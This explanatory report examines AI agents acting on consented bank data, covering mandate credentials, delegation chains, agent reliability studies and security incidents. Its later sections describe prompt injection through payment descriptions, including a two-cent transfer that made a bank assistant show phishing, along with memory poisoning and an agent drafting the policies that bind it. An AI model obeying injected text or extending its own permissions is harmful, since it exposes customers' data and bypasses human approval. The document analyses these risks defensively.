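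Companies, like consumers, need to prove that an agent has authority to act for them. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for organisations. Its working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes Agent Mandate Credentials, though the foundation has not adopted them as official policy. In the paper's example, a company's finance chief already holds a credential that proves her position. She issues a treasury agent another credential that sets out what kinds of transaction the agent may make, up to what amount, with whom and until when. The agent attaches the whole chain of credentials to each payment instruction. The payment provider checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and compares the payment with the limits. The agent never needs to hold the company's banking credentials.

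In the loan example, a credential like this could show the borrower that a "lender's agent" really works for the lender. It would not help her own assistant, because the chain begins with a registered organisation and she is a private person.

GLEIF separates what a credential can fix in advance from what changes afterwards. A mandate can set a limit of 100,000 dollars, but it cannot show that the agent has already spent 90,000 of it or that a government sanctioned the recipient this morning. Separate software, called a policy engine, has to check such things at the moment of payment. GLEIF lists five candidates to run it, all with commercial reasons to want the job: the buyer's bank, the payment network, the identity network, a specialised start-up and the buyer itself. GLEIF also leaves open how to prove that the running agent has the configuration the finance chief authorised. The credential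 also cannot settle whether a court will accept the finance chief's advance approval as enough human involvement.

Both proposals get harder to apply when one agent passes work to another. Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, address this in a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Suppose the borrower's assistant asks a mortgage broker's agent to estimate what she can afford. The broker's agent may use only the permissions that appear in all four of these sets:

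- *D*, what her assistant may pass on: balances, transactions, investments
- *I*, what the broker's agent may do in its own right: balances, transactions, payments
- *G*, what her assistant grants for this task: balances, transactions
- *P*, what the bank allows agents from outside: transactions

The effective permission is *D* ∩ *I* ∩ *G* ∩ *P*, which leaves only transactions. Each handover can only remove permissions, so an agent at the end of a chain never has more authority than the one at the start. Each step also records who delegated what to whom, when, and when the delegation expires, with a hash that ties the record to the earlier steps.

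The draft would provide proof that authority shrank along the chain and show where it came from. It does not make the agents at either end trustworthy, and the receiving organisation still needs a list of issuers it trusts, as it would for any other credential. Two organisations may also use the same word for different permissions, so they have to agree on the meanings first. Narrowing the broker's access to transactions doesn't prevent the broker from using them to sell the borrower insurance.

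*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources on how to identify agents and found a more basic limit. The techniques included verifiable credentials, zero-knowledge proofs and a scheme that writes a fingerprint of the model's parameters into its identifier, so that altering the model invalidates its identity. The paper concluded that none of them can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or manipulated. It appeared in April, before GLEIF's paper, but a mandate credential has the same limit. Every signature will still verify if hidden text in a bank record persuades the borrower's assistant to send her data to the wrong one of two permitted lenders.

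The proposals still have some use, because a limit on amounts or recipients restricts even a manipulated agent. But the record proves only that the agent had permission to act, and someone could easily mistake it for proof that the agent did what the user wanted.

### Agents that write their own permissions

Another problem arises when an agent helps to draft the rules that bind it. Lee and Lee (2026) of Korea Trade Network call this the authorship hazard in *Subjects, Not Authors*, a study of dataspaces, where organisations exchange data under contracts that software enforces. An agent might prepare a company's files for sharing, decide which fields are sensitive and write the access policy. It may have read an instruction planted in those files. Once the company publishes the policy, it governs what other agents may read.

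Lee and Lee hold that an agent should be subject to such policies and may draft them, but should never be able to make one binding. Their design achieves this by removing the agent's access to the publishing system, which accepts only a signed approval from a service that no agent can reach. The agent can still influence the person who approves its draft.

To measure that influence, Lee and Lee made 90 planned edits to a sample agreement and tested each one on 344,512 requests. With no filter, 75 of the edits changed what the software allowed or which duties it attached. Six edits left the policy text alone and only reclassified a field, much as someone might relabel an account number as ordinary business data. All six changed what the software authorised, and a checker that compared the old and new policy texts passed them all. Lee and Lee would have a human review classification changes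 too, but nobody has yet built the registry this requires.

Their other main experiment compared two ways of protecting sensitive fields. The fields reached the model in all 105 cases when its prompt stated the duty, and in none when software applied the duty to the tool call. But sensitive values outside the named fields got through in all seven tests. The results come from one prototype for trade documents, so the exact rates are a poor guide to banking, but the difference between instructing the model and enforcing the limit in software is too large to be due to chance.

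In FDX's brief, a consent-managing assistant approves wider access for a separate app, which comes close to the authorship hazard. If one company supplied both the app and the assistant, the agent would be extending its own permission, and the consumer's original request would be the only human decision behind it. Under Lee and Lee's remedy, the assistant could recommend the change, but a person would have to approve it. They estimate that a shared pool would need one human approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations. A consumer has no such pool, so she would have to approve changes herself, and she might not read them.

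### Whether approval protects people at all

In December 2025, a managing director of the State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, doubted that most customers read the fine print. He was talking about consent given by people, without agents involved, and his doubt comes from within the industry that the Account Aggregator network serves. ReBIT's April 2026 rules for consent screens make it easier to refuse but cannot ensure that customers read the terms. Sahamati's rule of one purpose per consent shortens each request but increases the number of requests.

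American evidence suggests that a completed connection does not prove that the user understood its most important feature. A survey by The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large American banks, found that 73 per cent of people who used fintech apps did not know that the apps had their banking credentials. The banks compete with those apps and benefit from alarming results. The finding also concerns shared passwords rather than tokens, so it is weak evidence of how well people understand a bank's own consent page.

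Asking for consent more often would help little. FDX accepts that one "yes" at the start may be too little for a relationship of several years, but warns that a prompt for every action would tire users and defeat the point of delegating. An agent that fetches data every five minutes would send 288 requests a day, and nobody would read them all. CIBA, an established method, lets an agent send a request to the user's phone and wait for her answer, but Otsuka and colleagues think it cannot keep up with the number of actions that autonomous agents take. It could still work for a few serious decisions, such as adding investment accounts or signing a loan, if somebody defines which decisions count as serious.

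To someone who doubts consent, a signed mandate may even make a borrower's position worse. Fourez expects the record of the mandate to help all parties settle disputes quickly and fairly. But if a borrower signs a 30-day mandate without reading it, the record shows that she authorised whatever the agent did within its limits, and a merchant or lender could use it against her. Verifiable Intent excludes dispute resolution, and FDX does not expect to define who is liable, so the effect depends on the law a court applies.

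Critics who think this way prefer limits that hold whatever she clicks. Unlike consent, such limits protect careless users as much as careful ones. An Indian Account Aggregator is barred from reading her data even if she doesn't read its screen. The stalled American rule would bar a company from using her transactions for targeted advertising as part of another service, however it worded the request. In Lee and Lee's test, software that blocked the named fields worked without needing anyone's attention.

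Fixed limits cannot replace the borrower's decision, though. Only she knows whether she wants this lender to see her account, and without her approval the bank has no reason to send anything. Limits on use also depend on a stated purpose. The American test is whether data is "reasonably necessary" for the product she requested, which is fairly clear for a budgeting app. But an assistant that answers any question about her money might need almost any data. FDX's proposal to limit an agent's authority by purpose faces the same problem, because someone must write down the purposes in advance, while users of such an assistant decide them as they use it.

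## Whether verified inputs make an agent more reliable

Regulated networks, bank APIs and signed credentials all rest on the idea that an agent does better with a figure from the bank than with one the borrower typed. That is true only if the bank's record is right, the agent reads it correctly, and the lender's decision improves as a result. A signature check helps only with the transfer of data from the bank to the agent.

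### What a correct record leaves out

The 52,000 rupees a month in the borrower's account is a verified fact about credits. The lender wants to know her income, which is a different sum:

- Credits = take-home pay + transfers from her other accounts + money that friends lend or repay + refunds
- Income = take-home pay + tax and pension withheld + pay that arrives in cash or in another account

Only take-home pay appears in both, so an agent can start from an error-free bank record and still overstate or understate her income.

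In the year to March 2026, leading Indian brokers ran 70 to 80 per cent of their income checks through the Account Aggregator (AA) network, according to IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem facilitates nearly 3.8 crore financial services in FY26* (2026). But Sahamati's *Credit Reimagined* (2026) reports that bank accounts and deposits made up 97.6 per cent of the accounts users linked between April and September 2025, so brokers presumably infer most incomes from payments into these accounts. Income-tax and provident-fund records would show a salary more directly. In August 2026 Sahamati still expected both sources to join the network, according to its press release *Account Aggregator Powers ₹3.82 Lakh Crore in Credit* (2026).

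The data on small businesses is similarly incomplete. The network can carry a shop's sales-tax returns, but these leave out its purchases, so an agent would see the shop's turnover and not its profit. Only one of the 16 lenders Sahamati surveyed used the returns to decide on loans.

A lender can also get a genuine statement for the wrong account. Lenders reported difficulty finding a customer's main bank account, often because banks in the network look customers up by mobile number and the customer has several. If the borrower's salary goes into an account registered under her old number, the lender may see only an account she hardly uses.

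Sahamati put the success rate of data requests at 65 to 70 per cent, up from 35 to 40 per cent, and expects better data quality to lift it above 90. It mentions persistent data-quality problems but gives no rate for wrong entries. A wrong entry is worse for an agent than a failed request, because the agent can retry a failed request or ask for a PDF, but a wrong entry has a valid signature, so checking the signature won't reveal the error.

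If the borrower finds a mistake, she can dispute it with her bank, but a correction there doesn't change anyone else's copy. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) measured a similar problem with official texts. The researchers asked five models 59 questions whose answers had changed when officials corrected a text, and gave them no documents. In 167 of 295 answers, the models gave neither version. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 gave the uncorrected one. All five models said that a test for plastic in contact with food was not mandatory, although the corrected EU regulation requires it.

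A person's bank entries should not be in a model's training data, so the closer parallel is the agent's saved memory. If the agent saved a figure of 52,000 in June and the bank corrects it in July, the agent will keep using the June figure until it fetches the data again. A continuing bank connection reduces this problem, as it does for an outdated salary credential.

The borrower may also need to show which figure led to a refusal. *No Trace, No Claim* (2026) gives the example of a database that overwrites an old record with a corrected one, so nobody can later tell what an agent could have known when it acted. The paper proposes an evidence contract, which adds to each query result a record of where the data came from, whether it is complete and what the database held at the time. Without a record like this, a lender could correct the borrower's file and lose the evidence that it had turned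 her down because of a wrong figure.

### Misreading a correct document

In *FinVerify* (2026), an agent asked about Walmart's performance reported that the company's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9 per cent, when it had risen by 65.6 per cent. The agent had used the table for total income before tax instead of the one for income from continuing operations. Running the calculation again would have given the same answer, because the error was in the input. A loan agent makes this kind of choice when it chooses between gross and net pay, or when it averages six months of credits although the borrower got a raise two months ago.

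The right choice may depend on a definition the agent hasn't seen. Contracts often give ordinary words a special meaning, and AI systems often show a model only a few passages of a long document. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) includes a contract question that a model answers correctly only when it sees the definition. A lender's policy might count only salary as "income", or include half of any rent received. An agent that has the borrower's transactions but not the policy will probably use the everyday meaning. Asking it again may not reveal the mistake, since the study also found stable errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer.

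*GRACE* (2026) grades each step of a model's reasoning about a supplied text, which gives some idea of how often models misread. The benchmark counts a step as unfaithful if, for example, it contradicts the text or goes beyond what the text supports.

| Models | Unfaithful steps |
|---|---|
| Three open-weight models with 27 to 35 billion parameters | 23.8% on average |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 30.8% |
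| Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters | 43.7% on average |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1% |

Suppose a loan assessment took five such steps and the errors were independent. A model that made errors on 23.8 per cent of steps would complete all five correctly about a quarter of the time (0.762⁵ ≈ 0.26). In practice, errors in one chain of reasoning tend to be related, and many don't change the final answer, so this is only a rough illustration of how they add up. None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026, which probably do better.

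Very small models are much worse at using the facts they are given. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave four of them the passage that contained the answer. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, matched the correct answer on 14.6 per cent of the questions it did not already know, or about 21 per cent after an allowance for formatting. Most of its failed answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in about a quarter of the failures it hedged or declined to answer. This result should matter little to a company that runs its assistant on a large hosted model, but an assistant that runs on a consumer's phone may use a model of this size.

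Larger models tend to make subtler mistakes. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) sorted 1,049 errors that three OpenAI models made as meeting assistants. The largest group, 27.3 per cent, were confident paraphrases of ambiguous wording, and another 16.9 per cent gave numbers or claims of completeness that the meeting did not support. These are shares of errors found by deliberately searching for them, so they don't show how often the assistants fail. Bank entries are also often ambiguous. A monthly "TRF R KUMAR" could be salary, rent or a transfer from the borrower's brother, and an agent that records it as "salary" makes a guess look like a fact.

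How a tool presents its data also matters. In Zhao and colleagues' reservation tasks, models went ahead 41 percentage points more often when a search only counted a second reservation than when it listed that reservation. In *No Trace, No Claim*, a 14-billion-parameter model ignored two fields showing that its result had been cut short and that the full set had 343 rows. If a lender's agent made the same mistake with the borrower's transactions, it could average the first few months and report the result as her income for the whole period.

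### The value of the borrower's own claim

The borrower's own figure is still useful when the agent has a bank record. In the folder tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that models were more careful when they were given a claim that a record could contradict. Stating the claim widened the gap between how often they acted when it was true and when it was false by about 50 points. A bank record of 52,000 looks unremarkable on its own, but if the borrower typed 60,000, the loan agent has a reason to look for deductions, a second account or a recent raise.

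Noticing the discrepancy is a separate skill. Each task in *KC-Bench* (2026) contains one planted conflict among the user's instructions, the tool outputs and the database. An agent passes only if it detects the conflict and never changes protected records. By that standard, a loan agent that silently overwrites 60,000 with 52,000 would fail even if 52,000 were correct.

Models are less dependable when they have no record to check. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested five models. All five at first rejected an unsupported claim of identity, but three later accepted it without any outside evidence.

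### Whether connected accounts improve an assistant's answers

A direct test would be to ask ChatGPT the same questions with and without a user's accounts connected, and have experts grade the answers without knowing which were which. When OpenAI launched its finance feature in May 2026, it published only one pair of answers, without grades.

OpenAI published benchmark scores for difficult personal finance tasks, with answers evaluated with help from more than 50 finance professionals. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the feature's default model at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. OpenAI compared these scores with those of its earlier models, so they show that the models had improved but not how much the bank data contributed.

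The score also combines the quality of a response with its accuracy. If the two had equal weight, a model could reach 79 with 88 for quality and 70 for accuracy. A user might want to see the two numbers separately, because a response can be readable but inaccurate, like the plan with an inflated total in OpenAI's own savings example. On FinanceAgent, a different test with tasks such as analysing earnings reports, the same model scored 60 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

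Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, ran an experiment closer to the missing one, though not with financial data. They had models extract facts about users from real conversations, then asked people to compare answers that used relevant facts with generic ones. People judged the personalised answers no better in 54.6 per cent of cases. Language models acting as judges scored them too highly, so a company that tests personalisation with automated graders may overestimate its value. Models also marked 20 to 40 per cent more facts as relevant than people did.

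This is only weak evidence against connecting accounts, because a budget depends on actual spending far more than most answers depend on someone's job or hobbies. But it does show that adding true facts to a prompt doesn't reliably improve the answer.

The same study gives a reason to prefer bank records to an assistant's own notes. A model inferred from one translation request that a user was learning French, and from a prompt for a fictional cover letter that a user had five years of marketing experience. Overgeneralisation, as in the French example, accounted for more than half of the facts that human annotators marked as uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues used a small checking model to send unsupported facts back for revision, the share that people accepted rose from 58 per cent to above 90 in a trial of 250 facts. Bank data avoids this kind of error as long as the agent reports only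 dates and amounts, but an agent that describes the borrower's habits is generalising again.

### Why lending volume proves little

In the year to March 2026, AA data supported an estimated 3.82 trillion rupees of lending across 36.8 million loans, according to Sahamati. That was 8.4 per cent of India's retail and small-business lending by value and 11.8 per cent by number of loans. These figures show that lenders find the data useful enough to build into their work, but not that they make better decisions with it.

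Part of the total is extrapolated. For the first half of that year, Sahamati collected figures from 16 lenders that accounted for 63.6 per cent of lending consents. These lenders reported 934 billion rupees of loans, which Sahamati scaled up to 1.47 trillion, assuming that other lenders behave the same way.

A more precise loan total would have the same weakness, because it counts a loan that defaults the same as one that the borrower repays. Many of the loans might also have gone ahead with an uploaded PDF. And a better decision is sometimes a refusal, which lowers the total. L&T Finance, one of the lenders in Sahamati's case studies, credits AA data with helping it detect borrowers who take several loans at once, which few applicants would volunteer. The lender benefits by not making those loans.

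Comparing defaults on loans with and without AA data would not show whether verified inputs make an agent more reliable, because the two groups of borrowers already differ. For small personal loans, a credit bureau's records are often enough, and lenders turn to bank data when a customer wants to borrow more or doesn't qualify on other evidence.

Sahamati's survey of lenders offers encouraging but weak evidence. Of 19 lenders, 17 gave the network at least three out of five for improving their ability to judge creditworthiness, and eight of nine expected loans made with its data to perform better than others. These are the opinions of companies that had already adopted the network, and Sahamati, which promotes it, collected some of the responses through WhatsApp polls.

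The figures on inclusion are also hard to interpret. First-time borrowers received 18.2 per cent of AA-supported loans at the institutions that took part. But CRIF High Mark (2026), a credit bureau, reports that their share of lending by India's non-bank fintech lenders fell from 14.2 per cent in June 2024 to 11.4 per cent in June 2026, while the AA network was growing quickly. The fall shows that lenders can become more selective while they receive more data, but it doesn't show that shared data failed to help, because the two figures cover different lenders.

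### What happens to borrowers who share

A literature review in the thesis *Essays on open banking* found little causal evidence on how open banking affects credit. One of the more detailed studies is Nam's *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing*, which analysed more than 2.3 million applications to a large German online lender between 2018 and 2022. Applicants could choose whether to share their bank transactions.

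Nam matched applicants who shared their data with similar applicants who did not. Sharing raised the chance of approval by up to 11.7 percentage points and cut interest rates by up to 2.2 points. Approvals rose most for applicants with low credit scores, while interest rates fell most for those with high scores. Nam found similar results among people who applied first without sharing and later with it. This comparison rules out fixed differences between people as the cause, though someone's finances may have improved between applications.

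Borrowers who shared data were also less likely to default than similar borrowers who did not. Nam's explanation is that people who know they are safer than their score suggests have a reason to prove it. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, sharing had almost no association with default. Nam takes this as a sign that the lender used the data to price risk, not to identify borrowers who would accept a higher rate.

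This is good evidence that sharing helps people who choose to share, but it only partly supports using shared data to make AI agents more reliable. Applicants who shared gave the lender more information, whereas an agent that replaces a typed 60,000 with a verified 52,000 gets more accurate information about the same thing. The lender also fed the data into its own credit score, and a language model that reads the transactions directly could misread them in ways the scoring system would not.

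*Breaking Barriers to Financial Access* (Alok, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) studies the launch of India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), an instant payment system that gives people a digital transaction history. *Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing* (Puri, 2025) describes the design. Some banks joined UPI earlier than others, so the team compared postcode areas where early joiners held many of the deposit accounts with nearby areas where they held few. Lending per head rose by about 20 per cent in the areas where early joiners held many accounts, and only fintech lenders extended more credit to first-time borrowers.

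The team found no evidence that defaults rose. This finding is solid for banks, where the estimates are close to zero and the margins of error are small. For fintech loans to subprime borrowers, the estimate is a rise of 0.6 percentage points with a standard error of 5.6, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 12. Shared data should matter most for these borrowers. The study's data also end in January 2019, more than two years before the AA network's public launch.

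More data can also widen lending without any improvement in consent or accuracy. UCLA Anderson Review's *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers* reports that Indian borrowers found it harder to get loans after they gained protection from intrusive data mining by loan apps. If lending rises after a bank connects to a consent network, the rise alone is not enough to tell whether the verified record helped or lenders lend more when they know more.

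A randomised trial could separate these effects from people's own choices. *Interoperable Payment Systems, Payment Flows and Open Banking Complementarities* (Argentieri Mariani, 2025) is a registered trial of this kind in Brazil. Firms in the treatment group receive a short video, WhatsApp reminders and help with sharing their data, and the researchers will use a survey and central bank records to see whether access to credit improves. Because the trial assigns firms at random, the two groups should otherwise be similar. The trial covers companies, so it will provide only indirect evidence about salaried borrowers.

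### What happens to borrowers who don't

Suppose 100 borrowers have the same credit score, and a lender knows from experience that 10 of them will default. Forty of the safer ones share their bank data, and only one of those 40 defaults. The other nine defaults must come from the 60 who did not share, so the lender's estimate of their risk rises from 10 per cent to 15. None of the 60 has become riskier, and some withheld their data only for privacy.

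Nam found this effect in Germany, where not sharing data slightly reduced the chance of approval. The effect could grow as sharing becomes normal. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, found that open banking in Britain helped consumers get credit and financial advice. In their model, everyone gains when companies use the data for advice. When companies use it for credit, competition increases, but privacy-conscious customers and those who cost more to serve pay higher prices, which cancels part of the benefit. Dosis and Lashkar (2025) model a market where an online lender uses data and a traditional bank uses collateral, and find that giving the online lender full access to borrowers' data can leave society worse off overall.

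By that logic, ChatGPT's budgeting feature is a safer use of bank data than a lender's loan agent. The distinction will be less clear if an assistant that reads a user's accounts to give advice also helps her apply for credit.

Nam's applicants chose whether to share their data. In India, about a third of requests were failing in 2025, so some borrowers who agree to share will still have no bank data. A lender's agent that treats missing bank data as a warning sign would count the bank's failure against the borrower.

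## Whether consented data access creates more attacks than it prevents

Lenders are wary of a borrower without bank data partly because the alternative, an uploaded statement, is easy to forge. When the lender fetches the transactions from the borrower's bank, the borrower can't alter them on the way. But the connection gives criminals something new to attack, and it shifts the harm from the lender, who loses money on a forged statement, to the customer, who is exposed when an access token is stolen.

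### What the rails remove

Reading a borrower's data at the source reduces errors, according to Mint Money's *Consent-driven credit* (2026). The effect on fraud is harder to measure because lenders can count only the forgeries they catch, and a default on a loan obtained with an undetected forgery looks like any other default.

Forgery is probably getting easier, though. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, warned in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that generative models produce increasingly realistic images, text and video, and that criminals can use them to get past banks' identity checks. The same models can produce a convincing payslip. As they improve, it will get harder to spot a forged document by its appearance, but checking where a document came from will work as well as before.

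Consent-based sharing also replaces some riskier practices. Sahamati mentions apps that read borrowers' text messages and emails for financial details, and apps that scrape net-banking pages. An app that can read all of a borrower's texts can also read one-time bank codes. According to Akoya's *Your customers' AI agents are coming* (2026), an AI agent that has a customer's password and can read her texts or email may likewise be able to complete the bank's second login check itself. Akoya sells banks an alternative to shared passwords, but the argument is sound, because the second check assumes that whoever has the password can't also read the customer's messages.

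Consented data access stops the simplest identity fraud, because an invented person has no bank records to fetch. It doesn't stop a criminal who has already opened a real account in an invented name. The bank will send that account's records with a valid signature, and every lender that relies on them will repeat the bank's mistake. Agents can hide the problem further. Fraud specialist Stephen T points out in *Response to Consultation*, an answer to the FSB, that a bank might verify an agent whose supposed owner doesn't exist.

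### Requests for the wrong permission

When data moves only with the customer's approval, criminals have a reason to target that approval. Stephen T describes "manipulated-authorization fraud", in which someone tricks a customer into giving an agent permission that is too broad or serves the wrong party. It resembles authorised push payment fraud, where the victim is persuaded to send the money herself. Every technical check passes in both cases because the customer did give her approval.

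The risk depends heavily on who can request data. Only companies supervised by an Indian financial regulator can request it through an AA, so a criminal posing as a lender would have to obtain a licence or break into a company that has one. DigiLocker accepts requesters from outside finance, and an American app needs only an agreement with an aggregator or a bank, so the security of these two systems depends more on how carefully each new applicant is checked.

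Licensing does not prevent a genuine lender from asking for too much data. According to NewsDrum, Ashwini Kumar Tewari, the State Bank of India managing director who doubted that customers read the fine print, also objected that a single consent covers all financial products. The network had about 225 million users at the time, in December 2025. Sahamati's rule of one purpose per consent addresses this objection only if members follow it.

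No breach of an AA appears to be public. This is only modest reassurance, because AAs store no financial data and the lenders that decrypt it are better targets for thieves. The public complaints in India concern lending apps more generally. Gothi (2026) reports in *Data privacy in digital lending faces rising judicial pushback in India* that in January 2026 the Delhi High Court asked the Reserve Bank of India to respond to allegations that some digital lenders had misused borrowers' data. The allegations do not single out the AA network.

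### Stolen tokens: the Drift case

In August 2025 hackers used stolen tokens to copy business records from companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent made by the sales-software company Salesloft. These companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. According to Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thefts ran from at least 8 to 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

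Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. If the intruders took the tokens then, the tokens still worked at least five weeks later.

The hackers exported large volumes of data and then searched it for passwords and keys to cloud services. Larsen and colleagues judged that the hackers' main aim was to collect these credentials. A support record can contain a password typed in years ago, so one stolen token can expose other credentials.

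On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, including the refresh tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Eight days later Google confirmed that the hackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, switched off the connection and advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

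The customers had properly approved the connection, and the attackers did not need to trick the chat agent or find a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Changing passwords would not have helped, because a token represents an approval already given. The records came from sales and support systems, but a bank connection through an aggregator works in much the same way. The customer approves once, and a company she may never have heard of keeps tokens that it can renew while she is away.

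The alternatives give a thief different things to take.

| Access through | What a thief needs | What it opens | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared password | The password, and perhaps a one-time code | Whatever she can do online, often including payments | She changes the password |
| An aggregator's token | The token, and usually the company's own credentials to renew it | The data she approved | Someone revokes the token, or her permission runs out |
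| An AA consent | Control of the lender's systems, including its signing key | Data under that lender's live consents | The consents expire, or customers revoke them |
| A signed credential with key binding | Her phone, past its lock | The facts in her credentials | The issuers revoke them |

Suppose 100,000 customers share their passwords with various apps, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of having a password stolen. Thieves will steal about 100 passwords a year. Now suppose the customers all connect through one company instead, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing every customer's access token to a thief. The average is still 100 thefts a year, but in most years nothing is stolen, and in a rare year a thief gets all 100,000 tokens at once. These figures are invented, and a professional security team should do better than 1 in 1,000. The company can also cancel every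 token in a day, whereas 100,000 people will not all change their passwords. Still, the number of attacks is a poor measure of harm when one attack can affect so many customers.

### A valid signature on text that an agent should not obey

A bank's signature proves where a record came from, but the bank did not write everything in it. The bank supplies the amount and date of a payment, while the payer usually writes the description. The signature covers the description too, but proves only that those words arrived with the payment.

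A person who reads an odd description in a bank record will probably ignore it. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the data it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Microsoft calls this a "trust boundary" problem, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Are Racing Into AI Faster Than Security Can Follow*, which covers a related attack through the tools connected to an agent. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Customers are usually warned about instructions hidden in websites and documents, as in Dang's *Prompt Injection*, an explanation from Germany's banking association, but an authentic bank record can carry such instructions too.

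Researchers at the security company Blue41 found that a single transfer of two euro cents could make the AI assistant of Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers, show a customer a convincing, personalised phishing message. The attacker needed no malware and no access to the customer's device. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) published the proof of concept on 29 April in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, after Blue41 had helped the bank secure the assistant. Making the assistant read-only would not have prevented the harm, because the attack worked by deceiving the customer, who had good reason to trust a message inside her bank's own app.

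In a second case, in August, a security firm found a more familiar kind of flaw in its own bank's chatbot, which could read customer data and trigger actions. The flaw was cross-site scripting, an old type of web vulnerability in which a page runs somebody else's text as code. According to Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026), an attacker could have compromised a customer's banking session when she asked the chatbot an ordinary question about her transactions. The bank quickly fixed the flaw after the firm reported it. A more careful model would have offered little protection, because the fault was in how the page handled the text.

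Positive Security showed that the harmful content could arrive in an uploaded PDF as well as in a payment record, so consented data access did not create this danger, but it does change who can cause it. A borrower chooses which file to upload, but anyone who can send her money can add a line to her bank statement, and an assistant with a standing connection may read that line before she does.

Hidden instructions are also harder to screen out in India's network, because the account aggregator (AA) cannot read the data it passes on. Only the bank and the lender can screen the text, and the lender has to check the bank's signature before removing anything, since any change to the signed text would make the signature fail. Signed credentials leave less room for hidden instructions. An "over 18" answer is either true or false, and selective disclosure withholds fields that the agent doesn't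 need.

If the lender deleted every description before its agent saw the file, the agent would be worse at telling the borrower's salary from her brother's repayments. A compromise is to give the descriptions to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only with a label from a fixed list, such as "salary" or "transfer". A hostile description might then produce a wrong label, which could still distort a loan decision, but it could not cause the borrower's data to be sent anywhere.

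### One agent with many customers' data

Hidden instructions in one customer's records do more damage if the agent also has access to other customers' accounts. Stephen T compares the takeover of an agent to ordinary account takeover, but "at machine speed, across many principals at once" (principals are the people the agent acts for). By late October 2026, the AA network had handled an average of about half a million consents for each company that requests data. Many have expired, but a large lender's loan agent could still have access to a great many people's accounts.

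The danger depends on how the lender sets up the agent's access. If each loan application runs in its own session, with permission to fetch only that borrower's records, a hostile description in her account can expose only her data. If one agent serves everyone with a single credential, the same description could put every borrower's data at risk. Separate sessions would not help much if they all read from the same memory. The FSB warns of memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's stored knowledge and influences its behaviour over time.

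Data can also leak when an agent combines connections that are harmless separately. Suppose a customer gives an assistant read-only access to her bank account and permission to read and send her email. Neither connection alone lets a stranger see her transactions. But a hostile message or payment description could cause the assistant to read her transactions and email them to an attacker, even though the bank connection is read-only.

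Sometimes the agent leaks data with no attacker involved. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the DRCF, a group of four British regulators that cooperate on digital matters, gives the example of an agent that manages an inbox and inadvertently shares credentials or confidential emails. The FSB makes a similar point about agents that fail to recognise sensitive data. Combining sources makes sensitive data harder to recognise, because the combination itself can be sensitive. A monthly payment to a clinic and a calendar entry marked "Thursday group" reveal more together than either does alone, and the customer consented to share each without picturing the two side by side.

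An AI product may also store bank data in several places, and a thief needs to get into only one of them. FDX lists conversation logs, transaction databases and a separate financial memory among the possible places, and different companies may run different layers of the product.

OWASP (2025), a group that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list for AI agents in December 2025, and four of its entries correspond closely to the cases above. "Agent goal hijack" covers hidden instructions, and "tool misuse" covers an agent that does harm with a legitimate tool, such as the email connection. "Identity and privilege abuse" includes agents that reuse or leak inherited credentials, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. "Supply chain vulnerabilities" covers compromised outside components, the nearest match for Drift. OWASP based its entries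 on real incidents, including one in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant quietly send data out. The list is good evidence that these attacks are possible, but it doesn't show how often they happen to people who have connected a bank account.

### Defences, and the tests of them

Most defences in use limit what a successful attack can do. Read-only access, which ChatGPT's finance feature has, stops an agent from moving money but doesn't prevent disclosure or deception, which were the main danger in the Bunq case.

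Short-lived access tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen one, provided that the refresh token is safe. In the Drift case, Salesloft had to revoke both access and refresh tokens. A token could instead work only with a private key, as a credential with key binding does. A thief who copied only the token could not use it, but one with as much access to the company's systems as Salesloft's intruders had might find the key too.

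Revoking Drift's tokens worked, but it could not bring back the records the hackers had already copied. Customers may not know that they need to revoke access. In The Clearing House's 2021 survey, 78 per cent of people who used fintech apps did not know that an app could keep reading their data after being deleted. Stephen T wants companies to rehearse shutting an agent down, with a time limit and a check that every credential it held has stopped working, including any it gave to other agents. Banks may not be ready for this. In a May 2026 survey of 230 American banking professionals that Stephen T cites, 34 per cent named shutdown procedures for AI models as the AI risk for which their institution was least prepared.

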